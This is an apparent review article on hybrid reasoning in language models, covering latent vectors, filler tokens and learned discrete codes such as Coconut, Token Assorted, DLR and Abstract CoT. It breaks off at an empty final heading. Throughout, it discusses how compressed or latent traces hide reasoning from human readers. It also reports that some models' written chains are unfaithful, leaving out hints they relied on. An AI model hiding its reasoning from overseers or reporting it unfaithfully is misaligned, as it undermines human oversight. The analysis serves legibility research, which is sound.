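# Hybrid reasoning in language models: mixing latent codes or soft tokens with text

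## How a chain of thought works and which parts of it can be compressed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning it writes out between a question and its answer. Writing out this reasoning makes models better at mathematics, logic and planning, and leaves a record that a person can check, but it also takes time and money. Since late 2024, several research groups have therefore built hybrid systems, which write part of their reasoning in ordinary words and represent the rest more densely as learned codes, blends of several words, or raw vectors. The resulting traces are usually shorter, but because they are no longer entirely text, it is an open question how much of the reasoning a person can still follow.

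In *Compressed Chain of Thought*, Cheng and Van Durme (2024) illustrate their method with a word problem. Jerry has two daughters on different softball teams. Each girl has 8 games, each game lasts 2 hours, and each team practises 4 hours for every game. If Jerry watches all the games and practices, he spends 96 hours at the field.

### One generation step

A model computes on numbers, so it first looks up an embedding for each token: a vector, often with thousands of entries, that stands for that token as input. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and mixes in information from earlier positions, an operation called attention. The vector that leaves the last layer is the hidden state. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write the step as

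$$H_t = \text{Transformer}(E_t), \qquad P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t).$$

Here $E_t$ holds the embeddings of the first $t$ tokens, $H_t$ holds the hidden states at those positions, and $h_t$ is the last hidden state. The matrix $W$ turns $h_t$ into a score $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which add up to one.

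Suppose a model has read Jerry's problem and written "Each", and its vocabulary has only three words. Scores of 3.0 for "girl", 2.8 for "game" and 1.0 for "team" give probabilities of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. The program draws one word at random using those probabilities, say "girl", appends its embedding to the input and runs the network again.

The text loses information when the model draws a word. "Game" was nearly as likely and would have started the working from the practice hours, but the text doesn't record that. The model can still use some of what the text leaves out, because later positions can attend to vectors that the layers computed at earlier positions, which the program keeps in memory (the key-value cache). Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, describes everything the hidden state represented beyond the chosen word as discarded at this moment, which is right about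 the written trace but somewhat too strong about the model. Only the chosen word passes from the top of the network back to the bottom, and it is also the only part of this process that a person can read. Passing it back matters because the number of layers is fixed, and a model that feeds its output back in can run a longer sequence of dependent calculations than one pass allows.

### What the words cost, and which of them matter

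Every written token requires its own pass through the network. Cheng and Van Durme calculate that a chain of $m$ tokens adds $m$ passes and on the order of $m^2$ operations in each attention module. When they timed GPT-4o on Jerry's problem, it took 21.37 seconds with a chain of thought and 2.81 seconds without one, and gave the same answer both times. One easy problem is weak evidence about the average, but chains on hard problems are far longer. In *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), correct solutions by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 6,472 tokens across four mathematics and science benchmarks.

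Hao and colleagues argue that models also put this effort in the wrong places. They say a model does nearly the same amount of computation for each token, although most tokens in a chain are there for fluency and a few require difficult planning. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same premise. Both groups offer it as motivation, and the better evidence comes from experiments that delete words and check what goes wrong.

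Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on multi-digit multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. When they removed every token that was neither a number nor a symbol from the multiplication training chains, accuracy hardly changed. They then packed each intermediate result into a single latent vector, representing each digit by ten slots with one switched on. Multiplication worked almost as well as with the full chain, while accuracy on 4-by-5 grids fell by 9%. When they merged neighbouring grid results, so that producing one vector could take three times as many operations, accuracy on larger numbers dropped to nearly zero. How a model stores a value seems to matter less than how much calculation it must do between one stored value and the next.

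Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, use a model's own probabilities to rank the tokens in a finished chain. They try deleting each token, measure the probability the model assigns to the remaining chain and the answer, remove the token whose deletion lowers it least, and repeat. On 1,000 grade-school problems, this procedure kept equations and mathematical symbols longest. It removed pronouns and other references early, and removed arithmetic phrased in words before arithmetic in symbols. In Jerry's case, it would remove "so for one of them" before "8 × 2 = 16". Weaker models trained on these pruned chains outperformed models trained on chains of equal length from TokenSkip, a method that relies on importance labels from GPT-4. Removing 30% of the tokens mostly damaged the surface of the text.

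All this concerns arithmetic, where the tokens that hold intermediate values are easy to identify. Zhu and colleagues concede that such tokens are harder to identify in general tasks. A word can also be dispensable even when the vector at its position is not. Cheng and Van Durme used a trained scorer to select which hidden states of a full chain to keep, and the selected states were usually at punctuation marks and articles. Presumably the vector at a full stop can hold a summary of the preceding sentence. Deleting words that look empty is therefore a different operation from compressing the vectors at their positions, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

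### From text only to no text at all

In an ordinary chain of thought every step passes through a sampled word. The opposite extreme is Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), the method of Hao and colleagues, which skips the draw and feeds the hidden state straight back as the next input. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, set the two kinds of step side by side:

$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \text{Emb}(y_{t+1}), \quad y_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}(W h_t) & \text{text step} \\ h_t & \text{latent step} \end{cases}$$

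Hao and colleagues first train a model on written chains of thought. They then replace the first step with latent vectors, then the first two steps, and so on, until only the answer is in words. The training objective measures only how well the model predicts the remaining text, not whether the vectors preserve the text they replaced, so a vector need not correspond to any sentence.

On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 model reached 42.9% with a written chain averaging 25.0 tokens, 34.1% with Coconut averaging 8.2 tokens, and 16.5% with no reasoning. When they kept the staged training but replaced each vector with a fixed dummy token, accuracy was 24.1%, so some of Coconut's gain over no reasoning comes from the training stages. On ProsQA, a logic task that requires searching a graph, Coconut scored 97.0% and the written chain 77.5%, but the dummy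 tokens scored 96.6%. The fed-back vectors clearly help on GSM8K, but it is hard to see that they add anything on ProsQA.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) proposed replacing the chain with a row of dots, known as filler tokens. If dots alone improved the answers, a model might also be doing useful computation that its written chain does not show. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a one-billion-parameter model with a learnable "pause" token and raised its GSM8K score from 7.5% to 8.5%, but only by using pauses in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Pfau and colleagues got a 34-million-parameter model to decide with perfect accuracy whether any three items in a list sum to zero, a task it failed without dots,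 but they had to train it on chains that spelled out a parallel solution.

Larger models can benefit from filler without the special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted meaningless filler between question and answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%, but Qwen 3 480B showed no gain on addition. Filler is also limited in a way that Coconut is not, because it gives a model more positions to compute in parallel but doesn't feed the last layer's output back to the first. Pfau and colleagues note that even a polynomial number of filler tokens leaves a transformer within TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems, while a long enough written chain takes it beyond that class.

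### One problem written four ways

Hybrid designs lie between these extremes. The table shows how they differ on Jerry's problem, counting each word, number and sign as one token. The code numbers and probabilities are invented, but the proportions follow published designs. Su and colleagues replace each block of 16 tokens at the start of a chain with one discrete code, an extra vocabulary item trained to stand for a stretch of reasoning, and leave the rest in words. Zhang and colleagues replace each sampled word with a soft token, an average of word embeddings weighted by probability, and return to normal sampling for the answer. Cheng and Van Durme train a model to produce a few dense vectors that approximate selected hidden states of the full chain. The table assumes one vector for every ten tokens.

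| Form | Reasoning before the answer "96 hours" | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| All text | Each girl plays 8 games of 2 hours: 8 × 2 = 16 hours. Each game also needs 4 hours of practice: 8 × 4 = 32 hours. That makes 16 + 32 = 48 hours per girl. Two girls: 2 × 48 = 96 hours. | 53 |
| Discrete codes, then text | C417 C088 That makes 16 + 32 = 48 hours per girl. Two girls: 2 × 48 = 96 hours. | 23, plus two markers around the codes |
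| Soft tokens, then text | (0.90 "Each", 0.10 "Jerry") (0.51 "girl", 0.42 "game", 0.07 "team") … and so on to the end of the working | about 53 |
| Dense vectors, then text | v₁ v₂ v₃ v₄ v₅ v₆ | 6 |

The compression rate is the number of text tokens that one latent step replaces. It is 16 for the codes, about 9 for the dense vectors and close to 1 for the soft tokens. The rate is a poor measure of how much a reader loses. The codes have the highest rate, but they leave the second half of the working as text, and a reader could infer from "16 + 32" roughly what the codes stood for. The dense vectors have a lower rate, yet they leave only the answer as text. The soft tokens save few positions, if any, and turn every word into a blend. Printing the most likely word at each position gives something like a sentence, though the model received the whole blend as input.

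### Legibility, decodability and faithfulness

The survey *Efficient Inference for Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that latent reasoning is more efficient but less interpretable, and that it is difficult to verify. "Interpretability" here covers at least three properties. Legibility is how much of a trace a person can read as it stands. Decodability is how accurately someone can turn a compressed span back into text that states its content. Faithfulness is whether the text, original or decoded, reflects the computation that produced the answer.

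A trace can be legible and still unfaithful. Zhu and colleagues altered one written value in the middle of a four-digit multiplication and let the model continue. The later steps often changed to match. For example, changing a carry from 2 to 4 changed the model's result for 8493 × 7 from 59451 to 59471. But when they changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the working for 7967 × 1000, the next digit changed and the product did not. The model had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1. The unaltered trace showed a correct digit-by-digit derivation, but the product did not depend on it. Such shortcuts made up the largest share of the failed interventions. Brauer and colleagues cite a related finding that reasoning models often fail to mention a hint in the prompt that they relied on. In some settings they mentioned it less than 20% of the time, in others much more often.

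Filler dots are the reverse case. They are unreadable as text, but Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values behind them in 82–94% of cases. They applied the model's output layer to the vectors at each dot to see which words those vectors corresponded to (a vocabulary projection), subtracted the average over many examples, and had a language model interpret the top 50 candidates. Without the language model's interpretation, the right value was among the top two candidates in 35–85% of cases. The tasks had a few well-defined intermediate values, which makes decoding easier than it would be for open-ended reasoning.

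To show that a model uses a value recovered from its vectors, one has to change the vectors and see whether the output changes. Hao and colleagues found that the first Coconut vector, projected onto the vocabulary, often matches an intermediate result of the calculation, but this is only a correlation. Brauer and colleagues copied the cached vectors at the dots from one addition problem into another. The answer to the first problem rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave it outright. The dots therefore carry information that affects the answer, though they rarely determine it alone.

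Kshirsagar ran a similar test on a chess model trained with Coconut-style vectors and got the opposite result. Replacing the vectors with a single fixed one, the same for every board, left the share of legal moves statistically unchanged, as did replacing them with random noise of matching size. Removing the vectors lowered it slightly, and play collapsed only when they were set to exactly zero. The result comes from one model and one measure of success, but if it holds, even an error-free decoding of those vectors into text would not explain why the move was legal.

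## Replacing the first reasoning steps with learned discrete codes

Coconut's vectors can take any value, so they can't all be listed and defined. Discrete codes come from a finite list. If each code stood for a recognisable piece of reasoning, a reader could look it up, and a language model could write it like any other token. Su and colleagues tried this in *Token Assorted* (February 2025). They first train a small autoencoder to turn stretches of text into codes and back, then train a language model on reasoning in which codes replace the opening text.

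### Learning the codebook

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input into a smaller form, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that form. In a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), the smaller form must come from a codebook, a list of vectors that the system learns along with the two networks. Su and colleagues use codebooks of 1,024 vectors for mathematics, 512 for mazes and 64 for logic puzzles. Their encoder and decoder have only two transformer layers each.

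For each chunk of 16 tokens the encoder computes one vector $\bar{x}$. The quantization step then swaps it for the nearest vector in the codebook $\mathcal{E}$:

$$q(\bar{x}) = \arg\min_{e_i \in \mathcal{E}} \|e_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2$$

Take a toy codebook with three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2), the squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the chunk becomes code number 1. The decoder receives the codebook vector together with one further vector, $g(P)$, that summarises the prompt $P$, and tries to reproduce the 16 tokens. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

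$$\mathcal{L}(X) = -\log p\big(X \mid f_{\text{dec}}(q(\bar{X}), g(P))\big) + \sum_i \|\text{sg}[\bar{x}_i] - q(\bar{x}_i)\|_2^2 + \beta \sum_i \|\bar{x}_i - \text{sg}[q(\bar{x}_i)]\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction term is small when the decoder gives the original text $X$ a high probability. (Su and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which would train the decoder to make the correct text less likely.) The other two terms measure the same distance, but the stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat whatever is inside its brackets as a constant. The middle term therefore pulls the codebook vector towards the encoder's output, and the last term, with strength $\beta$, pulls the encoder's output towards the codebook vector. Choosing the nearest vector gives the encoder no useful gradient, since a tiny change in $\bar{x}$ usually leaves the choice unchanged. Su and colleagues use the standard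 workaround of copying the decoder's gradient directly to the encoder.

The reconstruction term ties every code to existing text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) drops this tie and uses a reserved vocabulary instead, so that the model can follow reasoning paths that are absent from its teacher's text.

### Putting the codes at the front of the trace

Su and colleagues write a training example as a prompt $P$, reasoning tokens $c_1, \dots, c_{t_c}$ and a solution $S$. They replace the first $m$ reasoning tokens with their codes and leave the rest alone:

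$$\tilde{X} = P \oplus [z_1, \dots, z_{m/r}, c_{m+1}, \dots, c_{t_c}] \oplus S$$

Here $\oplus$ joins sequences and $r = 16$ is the compression rate. Two special markers enclose the codes. Each code has its own embedding, and the language model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction. During generation, the model samples codes exactly as it samples words, which is a practical advantage over Coconut's fed-back vectors.

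The main difficulty is that a pretrained model has seen trillions of ordinary tokens but no codes. Hao and colleagues addressed a similar problem by training in stages. Su and colleagues instead choose $m$ at random for each example, first picking a ceiling from {0, 72, 128, 160, 192, 224, 256} and then picking $m$ from the multiples of 16 up to that ceiling. If both draws are uniform and the trace is long enough, about 23% of examples keep all their words, and the average example has 73 tokens replaced by 4.6 codes. (This counts the ceiling of 72 as 64, because 72 is not a multiple of 16.) No example has more than 16 codes. The model therefore sees similar openings in both words and codes within a single stage of training.

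### Mazes and logic puzzles

In the maze task, an agent has to reach a goal behind locked doors by working out which coloured keys it needs and fetching them in a workable order, carrying one at a time. The written traces list the squares examined by a search algorithm, A*, and are long and repetitive. Su and colleagues trained small T5 models from scratch on 100,000 mazes. They drew ten responses per test maze and counted a maze as solved if any of them reached the goal. The model trained on mixed traces solved 62.8% of mazes, compared with 43% for the model trained on text traces and 3% for the model trained without search traces. With 300 test mazes, the 20-point gap between mixed and text traces is well outside chance.

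Responses also shrank by 937 tokens, from 1,312 to 375, but replacing 256 tokens with 16 codes saves only 240. Either the maze experiments used a higher ceiling than the one Su and colleagues describe, or the model also wrote much shorter searches, in which case the codes account for only part of the reduction.

The logic puzzles are smaller. ProntoQA asks a model to derive a conclusion from statements about how categories relate, and ProsQA builds harder problems of this kind from random graphs with more distracting paths. Fine-tuned GPT-2 models gave these results:

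| Task | Answer only | Text chain of thought | Codes and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA, accuracy | 93.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| ProntoQA, tokens | 3.0 | 92.5 | 7.7 |
| ProsQA, accuracy | 76.7% | 77.5% | 96.2% |
| ProsQA, tokens | 8.2 | 49.4 | 10.9 |

The lengths of the ProsQA traces suggest that little or no text remains in them. The written chain adds about 41 tokens to a bare answer, or 2.6 codes at 16 tokens per code. The mixed trace adds 2.7 tokens, so it is probably all code. Hao and colleagues got 96.6% on the same task with dummy tokens that carried no content. The gain on ProsQA, though large, therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the codes hold reasoning.

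### Mathematics

The mathematical experiments are the better test because most of the trace stays in words and dummy tokens are less likely to be enough. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 problems bootstrapped from GSM8K and the competition set MATH. They tested the models on those two sets and five others, which range from college textbook problems to olympiad problems. The table gives averages over all seven.

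| Model and training data | Text accuracy | Mixed accuracy | Text tokens | Mixed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MetaMathQA | 14.1% | 17.8% | 655 | 518 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MetaMathQA | 25.2% | 28.1% | 643 | 514 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 33.4% | 37.9% | 579 | 514 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DART-MATH | 40.4% | 40.8% | 529 | 453 |

Su and colleagues report an 8B gain on MetaMathQA of 5.3 points in their text, but their table gives 4.5. That average weights all seven test sets equally, even though one of them, from the Chinese college entrance examination (the Gaokao), has only 30 questions. The mixed model got nine of those right and the text model five. Without that set, the gain is 3.0 points.

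The last row, taken from an appendix, shows results with DART-MATH, a training set that puts more weight on difficult questions. With it, the text model improves by seven points and the mixed model by three. The mixed model's remaining advantage of 0.4 points again comes from the Gaokao set, and without that set the two models tie at 42.1%. (The text model's Gaokao score of 30.7% isn't possible for a single run on 30 questions, where nine right answers make 30.0% and ten make 33.3%.) With good training data, then, the codes seem to shorten responses by about 14% at equal accuracy, which is useful but isn't evidence that a model reasons better in code.

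Although the codes can only lose information, Su and colleagues suggest that compression helps the model focus on the tokens that matter. They compared attention weights on two questions and found that the mixed model put more weight than the text model on numbers and on words such as "earns" and "cost". Two questions are very few, and a high attention weight doesn't show that a token changed the answer. Another possible explanation is that varying the opening at random makes the model less dependent on stock phrases. To separate the two explanations, one could delete the same leading tokens, or replace them all with one repeated dummy token, and train again. None of the baselines in *Token Assorted* does this. The nearest is the pause token of Goyal and colleagues, which helped in their own work only when pretraining included it. Su and colleagues add it when fine-tuning models that had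 never seen one, and the 1B model then scores 2.1%, below the answer-only model's 4.6%, so this baseline provides little evidence for either explanation.

### What happens when no text is left

Su and colleagues also varied which parts of the chain they replaced. In one version, they turned the whole chain into codes at once. In another, they used a curriculum, replacing 16 more tokens from the left in each of eight epochs. In a third, which they call Poisson replacement, each chunk of 16 tokens has an even chance of becoming a code, regardless of its position.

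| What the codes replace | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all text) | 14.1% | 25.2% | 33.4% |
| First $m$ tokens, $m$ random | 17.8% | 28.1% | 37.9% |
| Random chunks | 15.1% | 20.5% | 36.3% |
| Whole chain, by curriculum | 7.8% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Whole chain, at once | 5.6% | 11.8% | 15.0% |

Replacing all of the reasoning text with codes greatly reduces accuracy. The 8B model scores 19.9% on GSM8K, compared with 80.1% with text reasoning and 11.8% with no reasoning. Introducing the codes gradually barely helps. The description of this curriculum is incomplete, however, because eight steps of 16 tokens cover only 128 tokens and most of these chains are longer.

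Su and colleagues explain the collapse by arguing that the remaining words anchor the unfamiliar codes to the language the model learned in pretraining. They also take the table as support for replacing text from left to right, because a fixed pattern is easier to learn, but the evidence for that is thinner. At 8B, random replacement beats left-to-right replacement on four of the seven sets, and without the Gaokao questions it is slightly ahead overall, 39.7% to 39.2%. At 3B, left-to-right replacement wins clearly, although the gap is smaller than the table suggests (the individual scores for random replacement average 23.4%, not the printed 20.5%). For a large enough model, keeping some text seems to matter much more than which part is kept.

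### How much fits into a code

Another possible reason for the collapse is that the codes hold too little information. A code chosen from 1,024 options conveys at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, and only if the encoder uses all the codes equally often. Spread over 16 tokens, that is about 0.6 bits per token. A random decimal digit needs about 3.3 bits, so a code that recorded three of them would have almost no capacity left for the rest of the chunk. The limit also applies to sequences, so four codes can distinguish at most $2^{40}$ openings, however the encoder divides the information among them.

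In Jerry's problem, a code for "8 × 4 = 32 hours" cannot specify that exact equation, because there are far more than 1,024 equations of that length and the codebook has to cover other sentences too. At best, the code can mean something like "multiply the number of games by the hours of practice", and the decoder must get the 8 and the 4 from the prompt. The decoder receives the prompt only as the single vector $g(P)$, so it may fail to recover unusual numbers. The language model can recover them more easily because it can attend to the whole question. But a result it computed several steps ago and recorded only as a code is harder to recover, and long chains contain many such results.

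The number of codes in a typical response can be estimated from the tokens saved. The 8B model saves 64.8 tokens on average, and each code saves 15. If the rest of the response stays the same length and the token count excludes the two markers, the model writes 4.3 codes, which replace 69 of the original 579 tokens, or about an eighth. Counting the markers raises the estimate to 4.5 codes. Both figures are close to the training average of 4.6, so it is plausible that the rest of this model's response stays the same length. This assumption is less safe for the smaller models, which save 129 and 137 tokens. They would need about nine codes to save that many, so they may also be writing less text.

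In the examples in *Token Assorted*, the codes replace the opening words of the solution, and the working stays in text. When asked how many days Mark must work to afford a bicycle, the text model starts by restating the question. The mixed model starts with codes, continues mid-sentence with "need to calculate how much more money he needs", and then writes out the subtraction and division. It correctly answers 25 days, while the text model answers 35, though one chosen example is weak evidence that the mixed model is more accurate. In a problem about the asymptotes of a graph, the model writes codes 773 and 514, and the text resumes at "the denominator", before any factoring. For the number of ways to choose 2 items out of 15, it writes five codes and then the formula with all its working.

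So a reader of these traces loses mostly preamble, which 10 bits and a prompt can plausibly capture. The opening may matter more on harder problems, because a model tends to choose its method there. If a hidden opening contains a bad assumption, the visible steps will follow from an assumption that the reader can't see.

### Whether the decoder makes the codes readable

Liu and colleagues group *Token Assorted* with latent methods that sacrifice interpretability for efficiency. In the *Token Assorted* impact statement, Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque latent tokens could raise safety concerns, but say the VQ-VAE decoder can turn the codes into readable text. Liu and colleagues also list the method's GSM8K accuracy as 37.2%, which is its score on MATH. Its GSM8K accuracy was 84.1%.

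Anyone with the codebook can look up the vector for code 773 and pass it through the decoder with the prompt. But Su and colleagues do not report how accurately the decoder rebuilds text, even for chunks that the encoder compressed. Their printed examples show code numbers followed by ordinary text, with no decoded version of any code. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), which compresses segments into blends of word embeddings, does report a reconstruction accuracy, of 0.855.

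A good reconstruction score would not show that the decoder correctly interprets codes produced by the language model, because the decoder is trained on codes that the encoder made from existing text. The language model learns to predict the encoder's codes, so there is some reason to expect its codes to mean roughly the same thing, but nothing in its training tests how the decoder would interpret a code it chose. The language model also has its own embedding for each code, separate from the codebook vector, and can come to use code 773 in a way that doesn't match the decoder's interpretation.

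The prompt makes this worse. Each code carries only 10 bits, so the decoder has to get most of its content from $g(P)$ and from its knowledge of how solutions usually begin. It could therefore produce a fluent and relevant opening for almost any code. One test is to give the decoder the right prompt and the wrong codes. If the output barely changes, it is based on the question rather than the codes. Another simple test is to check the point where the codes end and the words begin, since the decoded text should join grammatically with the visible half of the sentence. The decoder is promising, but there is no published evidence that anyone has tried it on the problem it is meant to solve.

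### Decoding codes that the model wrote itself

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) decode codes that a language model generated. They call their method Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) and describe it as the first framework of its kind, although *Token Assorted* appeared sixteen months earlier. DLR replaces the whole reasoning chain with codes, so only the answer is in words.

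Unusually, DLR builds its codebook from images of text. It renders each written chain as an image and passes it to the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model for reading text in images. The encoder compresses the image into at most 256 vectors, and far fewer when the chain is short. After adding a little random noise so that more of the codebook gets used, DLR replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codebook entries. The OCR model's decoder learns to turn these codes back into the original text. The language model then trains in three stages. It first learns to link codes with text by seeing each code sequence followed by the chain it stands for, then learns to produce codes followed by an answer, and finally improves through reinforcement learning.

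On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reaches 62.2% with an average of 6.5 codes, compared with 83.1% with written chains of about 120 tokens and 27.4% with answers alone. This is far better than the all-code version of *Token Assorted*, although the codes hold about as little information. With ten thousand entries, each code carries 13.3 bits, or about 0.7 bits per token of the written chain. Small codes therefore cannot be the whole reason that Su and colleagues' models collapsed. The evidence better supports the anchoring explanation. When Chang and colleagues leave out the stage that pairs codes with text, the GSM8K accuracy of the vision-language version drops from 63.3% to 49.6%. The model apparently needs text to connect the codes to what it already knows, but that text can be used in training and need not stay in the trace.

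Larger numbers still seem to reduce accuracy. On GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones, accuracy falls from 83.1% to 52.3% with written chains and from 62.2% to 19.3% with DLR.

DLR is interesting for legibility because its decoder never sees the question. The output must come from the codes or from what the decoder learned in training about how such solutions usually go, so a correct number is stronger evidence of what the codes contain than it would be in *Token Assorted*. In a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the decoded text multiplies 3 by 60 and then 180 by 3. This gives the right total, though the reference solution first calculates that there are nine sprints. The details around the arithmetic are unreliable. The decoded text changes James's metres to miles. In another problem, it changes the name of Eliza,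 who earns overtime, to Ethan and mentions "extra comic pays", but it reproduces her 40 × 10 and 5 × 12 correctly. Chang and colleagues regard such slips as harmless, and for checking a sum they mostly are. They are also roughly what one should expect when fewer than 90 bits must cover the structure of the argument and its numbers before any names.

During reinforcement learning, the decoder translates the codes that the model has just written. A separate frozen language model then reads the question and the translation, and the reward goes up if this second model answers correctly. Adding this reward raises GSM8K accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3% and makes little or no difference on the two easier sets. The reward is a sensible way to push codes towards meanings that the decoder can express. But the frozen model can presumably solve many of these problems from the question alone, so an empty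 or misleading translation may also earn the reward. Chang and colleagues do not say how often the translations led to the right answer, or how often the frozen model would have been right without them.

Their evidence that the translations are accurate is a handful of chosen examples, from which they conclude that the codes reliably carry the calculation. Another of their experiments shows that the codes affect the answer, since stopping the model after four codes lowers the score by 12.4 points on average, but not that they affect it in the way the decoded text describes. Testing that would require replacing a code whose translation contains, say, a 60 with one that decodes to 50, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

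One of the examples suggests that it might not. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. It yields 2,256,855 lemons a year, which he sells at $1.50 each, and costs $3 a year to look after. The question is how many years pass before he makes money, and the model correctly answers 1. The decoded reasoning multiplies the $90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12, and stops. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in reconstructing large numbers. But the decoded text contains no comparison of cost with income, and a person auditing the trace could not tell whether the decoder had misread the codes or the model had reached its answer without them.

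## Codes trained without any text behind them

The codes of Su and colleagues and of Chang and colleagues begin as compressed text, which gives a decoder something to recover. Abstract Chain-of-Thought instead starts with codes that have no text behind them. In *Thinking Without Words* (April 2026), Keshav Ramji, Tahira Naseem and Ramón Fernandez Astudillo of IBM Research add 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with names such as A, B and AA, and give each a random embedding. The model learns to write up to 128 of these codes between two markers, in place of a written rationale, and then answers in ordinary words. The codes have no assigned meaning, and no decoder has to turn them back into text. Training uses written reasoning only as information the codes can draw on.

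Ideally, training would raise the probability of the correct answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ across every code sequence $z$ the model might write:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \sum_{z} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Each term is the chance that the model writes a sequence times the chance that it then answers correctly. There are $64^{128}$ full-length sequences, too many to sum over, so the IBM method works with one sampled sequence at a time.

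### The warm-up loop

The warm-up uses 600,000 examples from a public set of prompts with written reasoning and answers, and runs for three rounds of two phases each.

In the first phase, the program lines up the prompt, the written chain, a code sequence and the answer. In the first round, for each step of the chain, the program draws a number between one and half the step's length in tokens, then picks that many codes at random. Jerry's working, which has four sentences and 53 tokens, would get about 15 codes. In later rounds, the model generates the codes itself from the prompt and the chain.

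An attention mask lets code positions attend to the prompt, the written chain and earlier codes. Answer positions can attend to the prompt, the codes and earlier parts of the answer, but not to the written chain, so the model can't predict "96 hours" by copying from "2 × 48 = 96". It has to solve the problem from the prompt or use information from the chain carried by the vectors at the code positions. Random codes are good enough to start with because the useful information is in those vectors, and the choice of code hardly matters at this stage.

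The second phase removes the written chain, because the model won't have one at test time. The model generates codes from the prompt alone, then trains with ordinary attention on the prompt, those codes and the correct answer. Ramji and colleagues use the correct answer whether or not the model would have reached it from the codes, so the warm-up doesn't directly favour code sequences that lead to better answers. The model mostly learns to answer well after whatever codes it tends to write.

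### What the bottleneck limits

Ramji and colleagues describe the first phase as an information bottleneck and state it as an inequality:

$$I(C; Y \mid X, Z) \le I(C; H_{\mathcal{Z}_{\text{abs}}} \mid X, Z)$$

Here $I(C; Y \mid X, Z)$ is the mutual information between the written chain $C$ and the answer $Y$: how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, for someone who already knows the prompt $X$ and the codes $Z$. $H_{\mathcal{Z}_{\text{abs}}}$ stands for the hidden states at the code positions. In words, the answer can reflect no more of the written chain than those hidden states hold. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that further processing cannot add information about a source. More codes mean more hidden states, so the cap on the number of codes also sets the width of the channel. (Strictly, the mask lets the two markers attend to the chain and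 lets the answer attend to the markers, so their hidden states belong on the right-hand side too.)

Both sides of the inequality take the codes as known, so it covers only the information that passes through the vectors, not what the choice of codes conveys. It also applies only when a written chain is present. At test time, the prompt and the codes determine the vectors at the code positions. Each choice among 64 codes can then add at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, or 768 bits over 128 codes. Any other benefit must come from extra computation on the prompt, as with filler tokens, although here the model also feeds each sampled code back in.

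### Constrained decoding and reinforcement learning

Left to itself, the model would normally carry on in words after the opening marker. Constrained decoding prevents this. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token outside an allowed set $\mathcal{A}$ to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi^{\text{abs}}(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)\, \mathbf{1}[a \in \mathcal{A}]}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{A}} \pi(u \mid h)}$$

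The allowed set holds the 64 codes and the closing marker, and $h$ is the whole sequence so far. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to "The", 0.06 to code F, 0.03 to code C and 0.01 to the closing marker. Rescaling raises the last three to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. After 128 codes, the program inserts the closing marker itself. It then lifts the constraint, and the model can write at any length.

Reinforcement learning is the first stage that rewards useful code sequences. For each prompt the model samples several trajectories, each a run of codes followed by a response. A second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, scores them from 0 to 10, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each score $R_k$ with the rest of its group:

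$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

Scores of 8, 6 and 4 give advantages of about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training then makes the tokens of the first trajectory more likely and those of the third less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its warmed-up version. The update applies to both the codes and the response, so a higher score afterwards may reflect better-written responses as well as better codes. The scoring prompt covers helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety, but it contains no reference answer and no criterion for whether a person could interpret the codes.

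### Accuracy and length

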